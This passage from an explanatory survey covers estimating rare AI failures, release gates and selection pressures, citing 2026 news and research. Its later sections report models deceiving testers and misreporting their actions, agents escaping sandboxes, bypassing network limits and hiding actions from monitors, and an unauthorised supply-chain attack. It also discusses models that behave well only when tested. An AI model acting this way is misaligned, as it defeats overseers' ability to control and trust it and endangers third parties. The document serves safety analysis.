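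Since 10,000 answers per request is expensive, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which samples from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the change. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in the direction that separates harmful examples from harmless ones. If the real model gives answer $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the unsafe one gives it with probability $q(x)$, and $h(x)$ is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others, the estimate from $k$ answers is

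$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i).$$

A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe model as under the real one counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimate will usually be too low if the real model fails in ways that the unsafe model rarely does.

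*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the original model and allocates more samples to informative partial answers. Both methods estimate the risk of one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmlessly rewording a prompt can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a developer also needs to know how risk varies across prompts.

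### Forecasting from test scale to deployment scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts the risk of unwanted behaviour across many more prompts than a developer can test. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to that prompt shows the behaviour. This probability is informative even if every test passes, because it can be much higher for some prompts than for others.

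Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. To forecast, Jones and colleagues convert the ten highest elicitation probabilities $p$ in the test set to scores of $-\log(-\log p)$. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each one, then extend the line to the size of the deployment.

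For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above about 1.7%.

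Their main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each one. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, for two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

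Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, an average of 1.7 means the others missed by at least 3.5 on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

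The forecasts were better when Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points on questions where no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

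The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover users who adapt their prompts to the model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion deployment prompts requires six. The method also assumes the tail is smooth. If one prompt in a million triggers a completely different kind of failure, the ten riskiest of 1,000 test prompts probably won't reveal it.

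### Estimating failures from a model's structure

Wu and Hilton tested whether they could use a model's internal activations to estimate the probability of an output that never appears in the sample. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input. They counted it as a "failure" when a particular token became the model's most likely next token. They used about 4.3 billion runs to choose tokens for which this happens on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs.

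Their main structural method is quadratic logit decomposition:

1. Record the model's activations just before the output layer for $n$ random inputs.
2. Split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that leads to the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
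4. Count the share of these that would produce the token.

Suppose a failure needs two independent conditions that each hold on one input in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each condition will appear about six or seven times, but the two will almost certainly never appear together. Multiplying their frequencies still gives the correct failure rate, one in 100 million. If the conditions instead tend to occur together, this estimate will be too low.

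Two importance-sampling methods that search for triggering inputs did better than this decomposition. Wu and Hilton remain interested in structural methods because a search can fail even when an estimate is possible. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, but easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random.

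Structural estimates could also help supply the missing gradient. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, training can lower the estimated probability of a failure that has never occurred. Training against an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because the developer must first find inputs that cause the failure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and test data but approached the rare event in stages. Its method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats. If a tenth pass each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. The alterations follow a fitted distribution of typical activations, and when that distribution had the wrong tails, the estimates were sometimes far too low.

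The best method depends on which errors matter more. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the staged method beat the decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. With much larger penalties for underestimates, the decomposition won because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have those in deployment.

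*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses no samples. The method beats random sampling on wide, simple neural networks, but only before they are trained. None of these structural methods is close to estimating the risk of a real catastrophe, which would probably involve a long series of outputs from a far larger model.

### When rare errors in the score attract the policy

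Failures can also survive because the score is wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A KL penalty keeps a policy close to a reference policy. In their analysis, whether this limits the harm from $X$ depends on how common very large errors are under the reference policy. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ rises, and light-tailed if it falls at least exponentially.

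Suppose a policy copies the reference policy, except that it produces outputs with an error above $t$ a fraction $1/t$ of the time. This raises the average score by about 1 or more for any $t$. If the reference policy produces such outputs with probability $q(t)$, the KL divergence is roughly $\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{t\,q(t)}$. The table gives exact values for one distribution of each kind.

| $t$ | KL divergence, heavy tail, $q(t) = t^{-3}$ | KL divergence, light tail, $q(t) = e^{-t}$ |
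|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the KL penalty falls towards zero as the policy exploits rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. If true value is light-tailed, its average stays close to what the reference policy achieves, because the two policies behave almost identically. Spot checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. At $t$ = 1,000, a check of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of finding nothing unusual.

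This is compatible with the worst-case guarantee that Brekelmans and colleagues proved for the KL penalty. It covers only errors $X$ for which the average of $e^{X/\tau}$ under the reference policy is at most 1, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. For a heavy-tailed error, that average is infinite at every strength.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes expected true value grow without limit if the error and true value are independent, both are light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and true value stays bounded however high the score climbs.

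Kwa and colleagues examined two small open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. They didn't search all possible sequences, and they warn that future reward sources may have heavier tails.

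The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, which may still improve true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set level. Clipping the reward would prevent the problem, but it would also hide how severe the largest losses are. That severity matters in fields such as trading, where real losses are heavy-tailed.

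### What makes a failure catastrophic?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) rejects the two most common reference points for judging how bad a failure is. One is the best achievable value, which regret uses. A regret of 50 could mean that a system gained 10 when it could have gained 60, or that it lost 50 when it could have broken even. The other is the worst achievable value, which is what a capable system would produce if it were trying to do harm. The paper concerns systems that cause a catastrophe as a side effect of pursuing something else, and these should do less damage than a malicious system.

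They propose two other reference points. Baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected value if nobody deploys the system. Orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected value of a world whose history has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, that history follows the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

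$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}).$$

So $\eta$ is the share of what people have built up, and would go on to build, that the system undoes.

Suppose a company's data and future work are worth 1,000 without AI, and disks full of random bytes are worth 0. Losing a database worth 50 is then 0.05-catastrophic, and wiping everything is 1-catastrophic. Now suppose the best possible system would raise the total to 1,100, and a malicious one could lower it to −9,000 by selling customers' secrets. Wiping everything would be only 11% of the way from best to worst, so a scale that ends at the worst case can make total loss look minor.

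Marklund and colleagues make a similar argument about the building game Minecraft. A world filled with random blocks would almost certainly contain no trace of a player's city, but it would also lack the buildings the player would hate most. They concede that the simplest distribution depends on the programming language, but expect all common languages to give similar results.

Their definition applies to expected performance, so it can miss the same failures that training and testing miss. If a system raises the company's value to 1,050 but has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out all of that value, the expected value is still 1,049.999. This is well above the baseline, so the system's performance isn't catastrophic for any $\eta$. To capture this risk, a developer would have to apply the scale to individual outcomes and limit how often they may fall below a chosen $\eta$.

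## What decides which systems are deployed?

After training, the developer chooses which candidate systems to release, in roughly two steps. A candidate must first pass release gates, which test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and for dangerous behaviour, such as exceeding its instructions. Candidates that pass then compete on average capability, price and speed, first inside the company and later among customers. Gates can also come before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

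### A gate and then a ranking

Write $m(\pi)$ for a candidate's average score, including any deductions for price and delay, $f_j(\pi)$ for how often it shows failure $j$ in testing, and $c_j$ for the highest rate the gate allows. The developer then solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; m(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_j(\pi) \le c_j \;\text{ for every tested failure } j.$$

Suppose a company has many versions of the database system, which differ only in the share $q$ of jobs on which they skip the backup check. With 1% of backups corrupt, a version averages $0.4 + 0.09q$ and loses data on $0.01q$ of jobs. Without a gate, the company would choose the version that always skips the check. A gate that allows data loss on at most 0.2% of jobs rules out every version with $q$ above 20%. The company would then choose the version with $q$ at 20%, which averages 0.418, over the version that always checks,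 which also passes the gate but averages 0.4.

When avoiding a tested failure lowers the average score, selection favours the highest-scoring policy that just passes, because a candidate gets no credit for being safer than the limit requires.

Nothing limits failures that no gate measures. Suppose some versions save time by leaving unencrypted copies of customers' data on a shared disk. If neither the gate nor the score records this, a tiny gain in speed is enough for such a version to win. A gate can even make untested failures more common, because once it rules out one way to get a high score, the top-ranked candidates are more likely to be those that use another.

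The gate can also lower the deployed system's average performance. Raising the limit from 0.2% to 0.4% would increase the winner's average from 0.418 to 0.436, and the larger this gain is, the stronger the commercial reason to relax the gate. If the most capable candidates also fail least, as Miller and colleagues found for many natural shifts in image data, the best candidate passes anyway and the gate doesn't lower the average.

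### What rankings reward

Most benchmarks rank systems by their average success rate, which doesn't show how reliable a system is on any one job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this better with its time horizons. A model's 50% horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% chance. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon at about 3 hours.

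METR fits a logistic curve to success rates, so the odds of success improve by a constant factor each time task length halves. Raising the success rate from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 80% (4 to 1) takes 2.4 halvings, from 16 hours to 3. On the same curve, a 99% success rate (99 to 1) would take eight halvings, down to about four minutes. This is a long extrapolation, and a few faulty test tasks could change the result a lot. Still, a customer who needs 99% reliability learns little from a ranking of systems by the task length at which they succeed half the time.

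Requiring success on every attempt can change how models rank. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, this requirement moved GPT-6 Astra from fifth place to second, so at least three of the four models that beat it on single attempts were less consistent.

The top score also tends to overstate how good the chosen system is. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good, and each has a 60% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks in a benchmark. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above 60%, so the winner looks about 4 points better than it is.

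If the candidates' true abilities also vary, with standard deviation $\tau$, and luck has standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

When the two are equal, half the winner's lead is luck. Testing the winner on new tasks gives an unbiased estimate of its score, but by then the developer may have discarded a better candidate.

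A version that loses data too often can also pass the deployment test by luck. Suppose the company tests each version on 1,000 jobs and allows two data losses. A version whose true rate of data loss is 0.4%, twice the limit, passes 24% of the time. If the company tries five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. With 10,000 test jobs and 20 permitted losses, the chance that at least one of the five passes is below 1%. A developer who keeps submitting new versions therefore needs much larger tests than one who submits a single version.

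### Gates that changed the outcome in 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a pass-or-fail test overriding a ranking. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because it failed internal safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and that in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

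Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model completed complex tasks more successfully and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it persist through obstacles. A gate matters in this kind of trade-off because persistence raises the average score but also makes an agent more likely to overstep.

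Security concerns can also stop training. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

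A second pause followed an incident on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training, a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Under OpenAI's August rules for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

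OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

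The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

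### Gates that let failures through

GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release, also had trouble staying within its instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

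These rates probably overstate the risk to ordinary users, because the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The model may also have behaved differently if it realised the targets were simulated. But the failure became more common from one released model to the next while average capability rose. This can happen when no release gate measures the failure, or when the gate's limit is high enough to permit an increase. The published results don't show which explanation applies.

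Developers can also change the gate. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under this policy, the limit $c_j$ is weakest when competitors are closest.

Anthropic later delayed its work without such a pledge. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release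 of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also held back the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software engineer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company chose both the original date and the new one. Anthropic also decides when the work is good enough. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

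The essay adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, and that the company released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. As the essay concedes, the prospectus makes the delay more likely to be real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The new releases show that the stricter standard held back the next generation of models more than the current one.

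### What law and liability add

Both companies set their own conditions for release and judged whether they had met them. Neither attributed any of these delays to a lawsuit, an insurer or a regulator. Anthropic and several competitors also signed an agreement with President Trump in 2026, but in it they committed to policing themselves.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In November he proposed legislation under which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release or even internal training. Developers couldn't loosen a shared legal requirement when a competitor caught up, as they could a voluntary one. They would also lose less ground to competitors by complying, because competitors would face the same limit.

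Amodei also argues that competition can favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from Amodei, who has an interest in its being true.

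Liability works through the score instead of the gate. If courts make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, a developer who maximises profit will in effect maximise

$$m(\pi) - \sum_j h_j f_j(\pi),$$

where $h_j$ is the expected payment for each failure of type $j$ and $f_j$ is now its rate in actual use. The sum includes failures that no gate tests, provided that victims can trace them to the system. It also rewards a developer for going below a gate's limit. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a failure causes \$500 billion of damage and the company is worth \$100 billion, at most a fifth of the harm enters its calculation. Liability therefore discourages frequent, moderate failures more effectively than rare, enormous ones.

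Insurers could impose their own requirements by refusing to cover systems that fail certain tests. But to set a premium, they need to estimate how often a failure will happen, and ordinary testing can't provide that estimate for rare failures. There is little public evidence so far that liability or insurance has changed which frontier model a company released. Securities law has had a smaller effect by making companies disclose how safety measures could hurt their business. According to the Tech Trenches essay, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

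### Good behaviour under test

Even a strict, well-enforced gate depends only on how a system behaves in tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats a system's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, such as a wish to help the user or a wish to score well. In this model, a pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to reinforce the pattern or developers to deploy the system.

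The model implies that several kinds of motivation do equally well in selection. One kind of system wants high reward or wants to be selected. Another wants something unrelated and behaves well because deployment will help it get that. A third has a mixture of habits and drives that happens to produce the behaviour developers select. A system that wants what its developers intended can do as well as these only if developers reliably reward the behaviour they intend.

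Suppose a developer has 100 candidates. Sixty behave well everywhere, ten behave well only when they recognise a test, and thirty misbehave openly. A pre-deployment test that catches all open misbehaviour removes the thirty. The share of candidates that would misbehave in deployment falls from 40% to about 14%, but the test can't detect any of the ten bad candidates that remain.

If the developer now retrains the thirty until they pass, and half of them learn to behave well only under test, all 100 candidates will pass but 25 would misbehave in deployment. The pass rate therefore matters less than whether retraining removes a failure or hides it. The same question applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI plans to find the cause of its regression and keep refining the underlying model.

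*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises the same concern, that training may improve results on alignment tests without changing the model's motives. The grader-following that Højmark and colleagues measured is some evidence that this can happen, since a model may follow a test's standards only when it believes it is being tested.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the selection model also leaves out how a system's motives may change when the system reflects on them. A system could therefore pass every gate honestly and still develop different motives during long use.

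### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

If passing a gate doesn't settle what a system is aiming for, its deployer still has to decide how much to delegate to it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses this decision with a medical example. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. A hospital knows what share $p$ of a group would benefit, but not which patients. An AI has more information about each patient and chooses whom to treat. It either maximises or minimises the hospital's payoff, and the hospital doesn't know which.

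The hospital controls two things. It fixes the share $r$ of patients who get the treatment, and it limits how informative the AI's inputs can be. It then judges each arrangement by

$$\eta\, v_{\text{worst}} + (1-\eta)\, v_{\text{best}},$$

where $\eta$ is the weight it puts on the worst case. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its inputs are as useful as the limits allow. In the worst case, it is misaligned and can use its inputs to do as much harm as the limits allow.

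Suppose 4/9 of the patients would benefit.

1. With unrestricted inputs, the AI may know exactly whom the treatment helps. If the hospital treats a share $r$ of up to 4/9, an aligned AI picks only patients who benefit, for a payoff of $r$. A misaligned one picks only patients who are harmed, for $-r$.
2. The arrangement is then worth $(1-2\eta)r$, so the hospital should use the AI only if $\eta$ is below one half. Lowering $r$ reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally.
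3. Now suppose the hospital restricts the inputs so that they can never show a patient's chance of benefiting to be below 1/3. Because the average is 4/9, the inputs can identify at most $(4/9 - 1/3)/(1 - 1/3) = 1/6$ of the patients as certain to benefit.
4. If the hospital treats 1/6 of the patients, an aligned AI earns 1/6. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick patients with a 1/3 chance, which gives $1/6 \times (1/3 - 2/3) = -1/18$. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

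With $\eta$ = 5/8, the restricted arrangement is worth 1/36, compared with 0 for ignoring the AI and −1/9 for treating 4/9 of the patients with unrestricted inputs. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the restricted arrangement is the best one for this $\eta$.

The best restriction is one-sided. When a treatment usually fails, the hospital limits evidence that clearly identifies who will be harmed, but lets the AI see evidence that clearly identifies who will benefit. When the treatment usually works, the hospital limits the second kind of evidence instead. If $p$ is below one half, the best lower limit on a patient's apparent chance of benefiting is $1 - \sqrt{(1-p)/(2\eta)}$, as long as this is between 0 and $p$.

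A hospital that puts more weight on the worst case uses the AI for fewer groups. Fudenberg and Liang's example has three age groups, and we can calculate the weight at which the hospital stops using the AI for each group.

| Age group | Share who benefit | Hospital ignores the AI when $\eta$ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

The AI stays in use longest where the decision is most evenly balanced. The lower limit on a patient's chance can't exceed the group's average, so in the oldest group that limit can't protect patients much from a misaligned AI.

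The weight $\eta$ can also be read as a probability, because a risk-neutral hospital that assigns probability $\eta$ to the worst case and $1-\eta$ to the best case would maximise the same expression. If $\eta$ is 5%, the hospital would give the AI unrestricted inputs for all three groups. This result assumes that harm and benefit are equally large. If a harmful treatment does 50 times as much harm as a helpful one does good, then for a group in which at most half benefit, unrestricted inputs are worthwhile only if $\eta$ is below 1/51, or about 2%.

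For AI agents, the result suggests that capping the number of jobs an agent does reduces its use without making each job more worth the risk, whereas limiting what the agent can read may do both. The result is harder to apply to a language model, because the hospital must know how informative the inputs could be, and free text such as clinical notes may reveal more than anyone expects. Fudenberg and Liang also model a single decision by an AI that is either fully aligned or fully opposed. Over many decisions, the hospital could learn from the outcomes, but a misaligned AI could behave well until the stakes were high enough.

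## What do evolution, markets and coherence arguments say about selection?

A release decision is a single round of selection. Over many rounds the results build on one another, and the policy that does best in one round may not be the one that lasts. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes looking for theorems that show what kind of agent natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. A theorem may do this indirectly, by proving that any agent without some property does worse than another available agent.

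Existing results on selection cover the growth of populations and wealth, competition among traders, and the consistency of an agent's choices. None favours maximin in general, though some favour more caution than maximising the average does.

### Growth under shared and independent risk

Suppose policies that do well get copied more. In each round, the number of copies of a risky policy changes by a factor of 1.8 or 0.5 with equal odds, for an average of 1.15. The number of copies of a safe policy always grows by a factor of 1.05.

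If each copy's luck is independent, good and bad luck nearly cancel out in a large population, so the risky type grows by about 15% a round and takes over. If all copies of the risky type share the same luck, one good round and one bad round multiply its population by $1.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. The typical factor per round is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, so the risky type shrinks while the safe type grows.

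In general, let $g_t$ be the factor by which a population of size $N_t$ grows in round $t$, starting from $N_0 = 1$. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\log N_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log g_t \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[\log g],$$

because the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. Selection therefore favours the type with the highest expected logarithm of growth, which is also the type with the highest geometric mean. With independent risk, the averaging happens inside each round, so the growth rate is $\log \mathbb{E}[g]$ instead. This is never lower, because the logarithm is concave.

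The risky type's expected population still grows by 15% a round when the risk is shared. After 100 rounds it is more than a million times the starting size, but nearly all of that expectation comes from a few histories with unusually many good rounds. The risky type outgrows the safe one only if at least 58 of the 100 rounds are good, which has a probability of about 7%. Over 1,000 rounds, the probability that it outgrows the safe type is below one in a million.

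Gamblers call the same rule the Kelly criterion. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time. A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything each time and goes broke at the first loss. A maximin gambler never bets. The Kelly gambler stakes 20% of current wealth, which maximises its expected logarithm, and that wealth typically grows by about 2% a round. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) repeats the economist Paul Samuelson's objection that this rule is optimal only for an investor with logarithmic utility. The objection is sound as advice to investors, but it doesn't affect the prediction about who will end up with most of the money.

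Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that evolution selects the type with the most expected offspring when the environment is fixed. When the environment varies at random, the selected type is strictly less averse to independent risk than to risk that affects everyone together. It may even choose an independent gamble that looks worse to the individual in every respect. In the example above, an independent gamble between 1.7 and 0.4 is worse for each individual than the shared gamble between 1.8 and 0.5. But the independent gamble averages 1.05, so a population that takes it grows by 5% a round, while one that takes the shared gamble shrinks by 5%.

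Most real risks are partly shared. If luck is shared in a fraction $c$ of rounds and independent in the rest, the risky type's growth rate is $c \log 0.95 + (1-c)\log 1.15$. The safe type outgrows the risky type once $c$ exceeds about 47%.

### How the growth rule differs from maximin

An example from Brennan and Lo shows the difference. In 60% of generations, everyone who takes action $a$ has three offspring and everyone who takes action $b$ has none. In the other 40%, the results are reversed.

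| Share taking action $a$ | Average growth factor | Worst growth factor | Typical growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 0 | 0 (extinction) |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first row has the best average, but the population has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten generations. The maximin choice, an even split, guarantees 50% growth each generation. Selection favours the 60% split because it grows slightly faster in the long run, even though it does worse in bad years. Brennan and Lo use this result to explain why people and animals often match their choices to the odds instead of always picking the more likely option.

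The growth rule resembles a worst-case rule only when an outcome wipes out the whole type. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a tiny chance that all members die together outweighs any gain. Near-extinction has a much smaller effect. Suppose a type normally grows by 20% a round, but one round in 1,000 kills 99% of its members. Its long-run average growth is still about 19% a round, so it outgrows a safe type that grows by 5%, even though maximin would choose the safe type.

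If the disaster instead kills every member of the risky type, the safe type eventually wins, but that may take a long time. There is a 90% chance that the disaster doesn't happen in the first 100 rounds, and if it doesn't, the risky type is by then about 600,000 times as numerous as the safe one. A theorem about the limit can therefore be a poor guide to what happens in a realistic number of rounds.

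### Mixed populations and inherited luck

A population usually grows faster with a mix of risk attitudes than if everyone is cautious. Heller and Nehama (2023) give an example in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*. A safe option multiplies the population by 1, while a gamble multiplies it by 4 or 0.25 with equal probability, with the same outcome for everyone who takes it. If everyone chooses the safe option, or everyone gambles, the typical growth factor is 1. If half gamble and half choose the safe option, the population multiplies by 2.5 or 0.625, for a typical factor of 1.25.

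The share of the population that should take the gamble provably depends on two averages of the gamble. Nobody should take it if its ordinary mean is no higher than the safe factor, and everybody should if its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is at least as high as the safe factor. In between, the population should split. The gamble between 1.8 and 0.5 has a mean of 1.15 and a harmonic mean of 0.78, so the population should split when the safe factor is 1.05. Growth is fastest when about 25% take the gamble, at 6.3% a round compared with 5% for the safe option alone.

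A population can produce this split if its individuals have different attitudes to risk. In Heller and Nehama's optimal population, the boldest individuals are risk-neutral and the most cautious value a shared gamble at its harmonic mean. This mixture must be renewed in every generation, because if offspring always inherited their parents' attitude to risk, the safe lineage would take over as before. The model also allows only one risky option at a time.

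Luck that passes from parent to offspring has the opposite effect to luck shared across a generation. *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving* (Heller and Robson, 2021) gives an example in which 10% of individuals draw an annual birth rate of 5% and the rest draw zero, so the average is 0.5%. Offspring inherit their parent's rate. If individuals redraw their rates about once in 100 years, the population grows by more than 4% a year, because the lucky families make up a growing share of it. Selection then favours gambles with a small chance of a very good result, even among individuals who are otherwise risk-averse.

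The timing of shared risk also matters, because selection favours extra caution mainly against abrupt, shared losses. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) separates gradual changes in birth and death rates from disasters that cut the population at once. In continuous time, a population that spends equal time growing at 0% and 10% ends up the same size as one that grows steadily at 5%, so the variation does not reduce growth. But losing 99% of the population at once lowers the logarithm of its size by 4.6, whereas the same expected loss, spread independently over many individuals and moments, lowers it by only about 0.99.

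### What competition in markets selects

Economists have long used a selection argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit and investors hold accurate beliefs. The argument is that firms and investors that do otherwise lose money and eventually disappear. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys how well this argument holds up.

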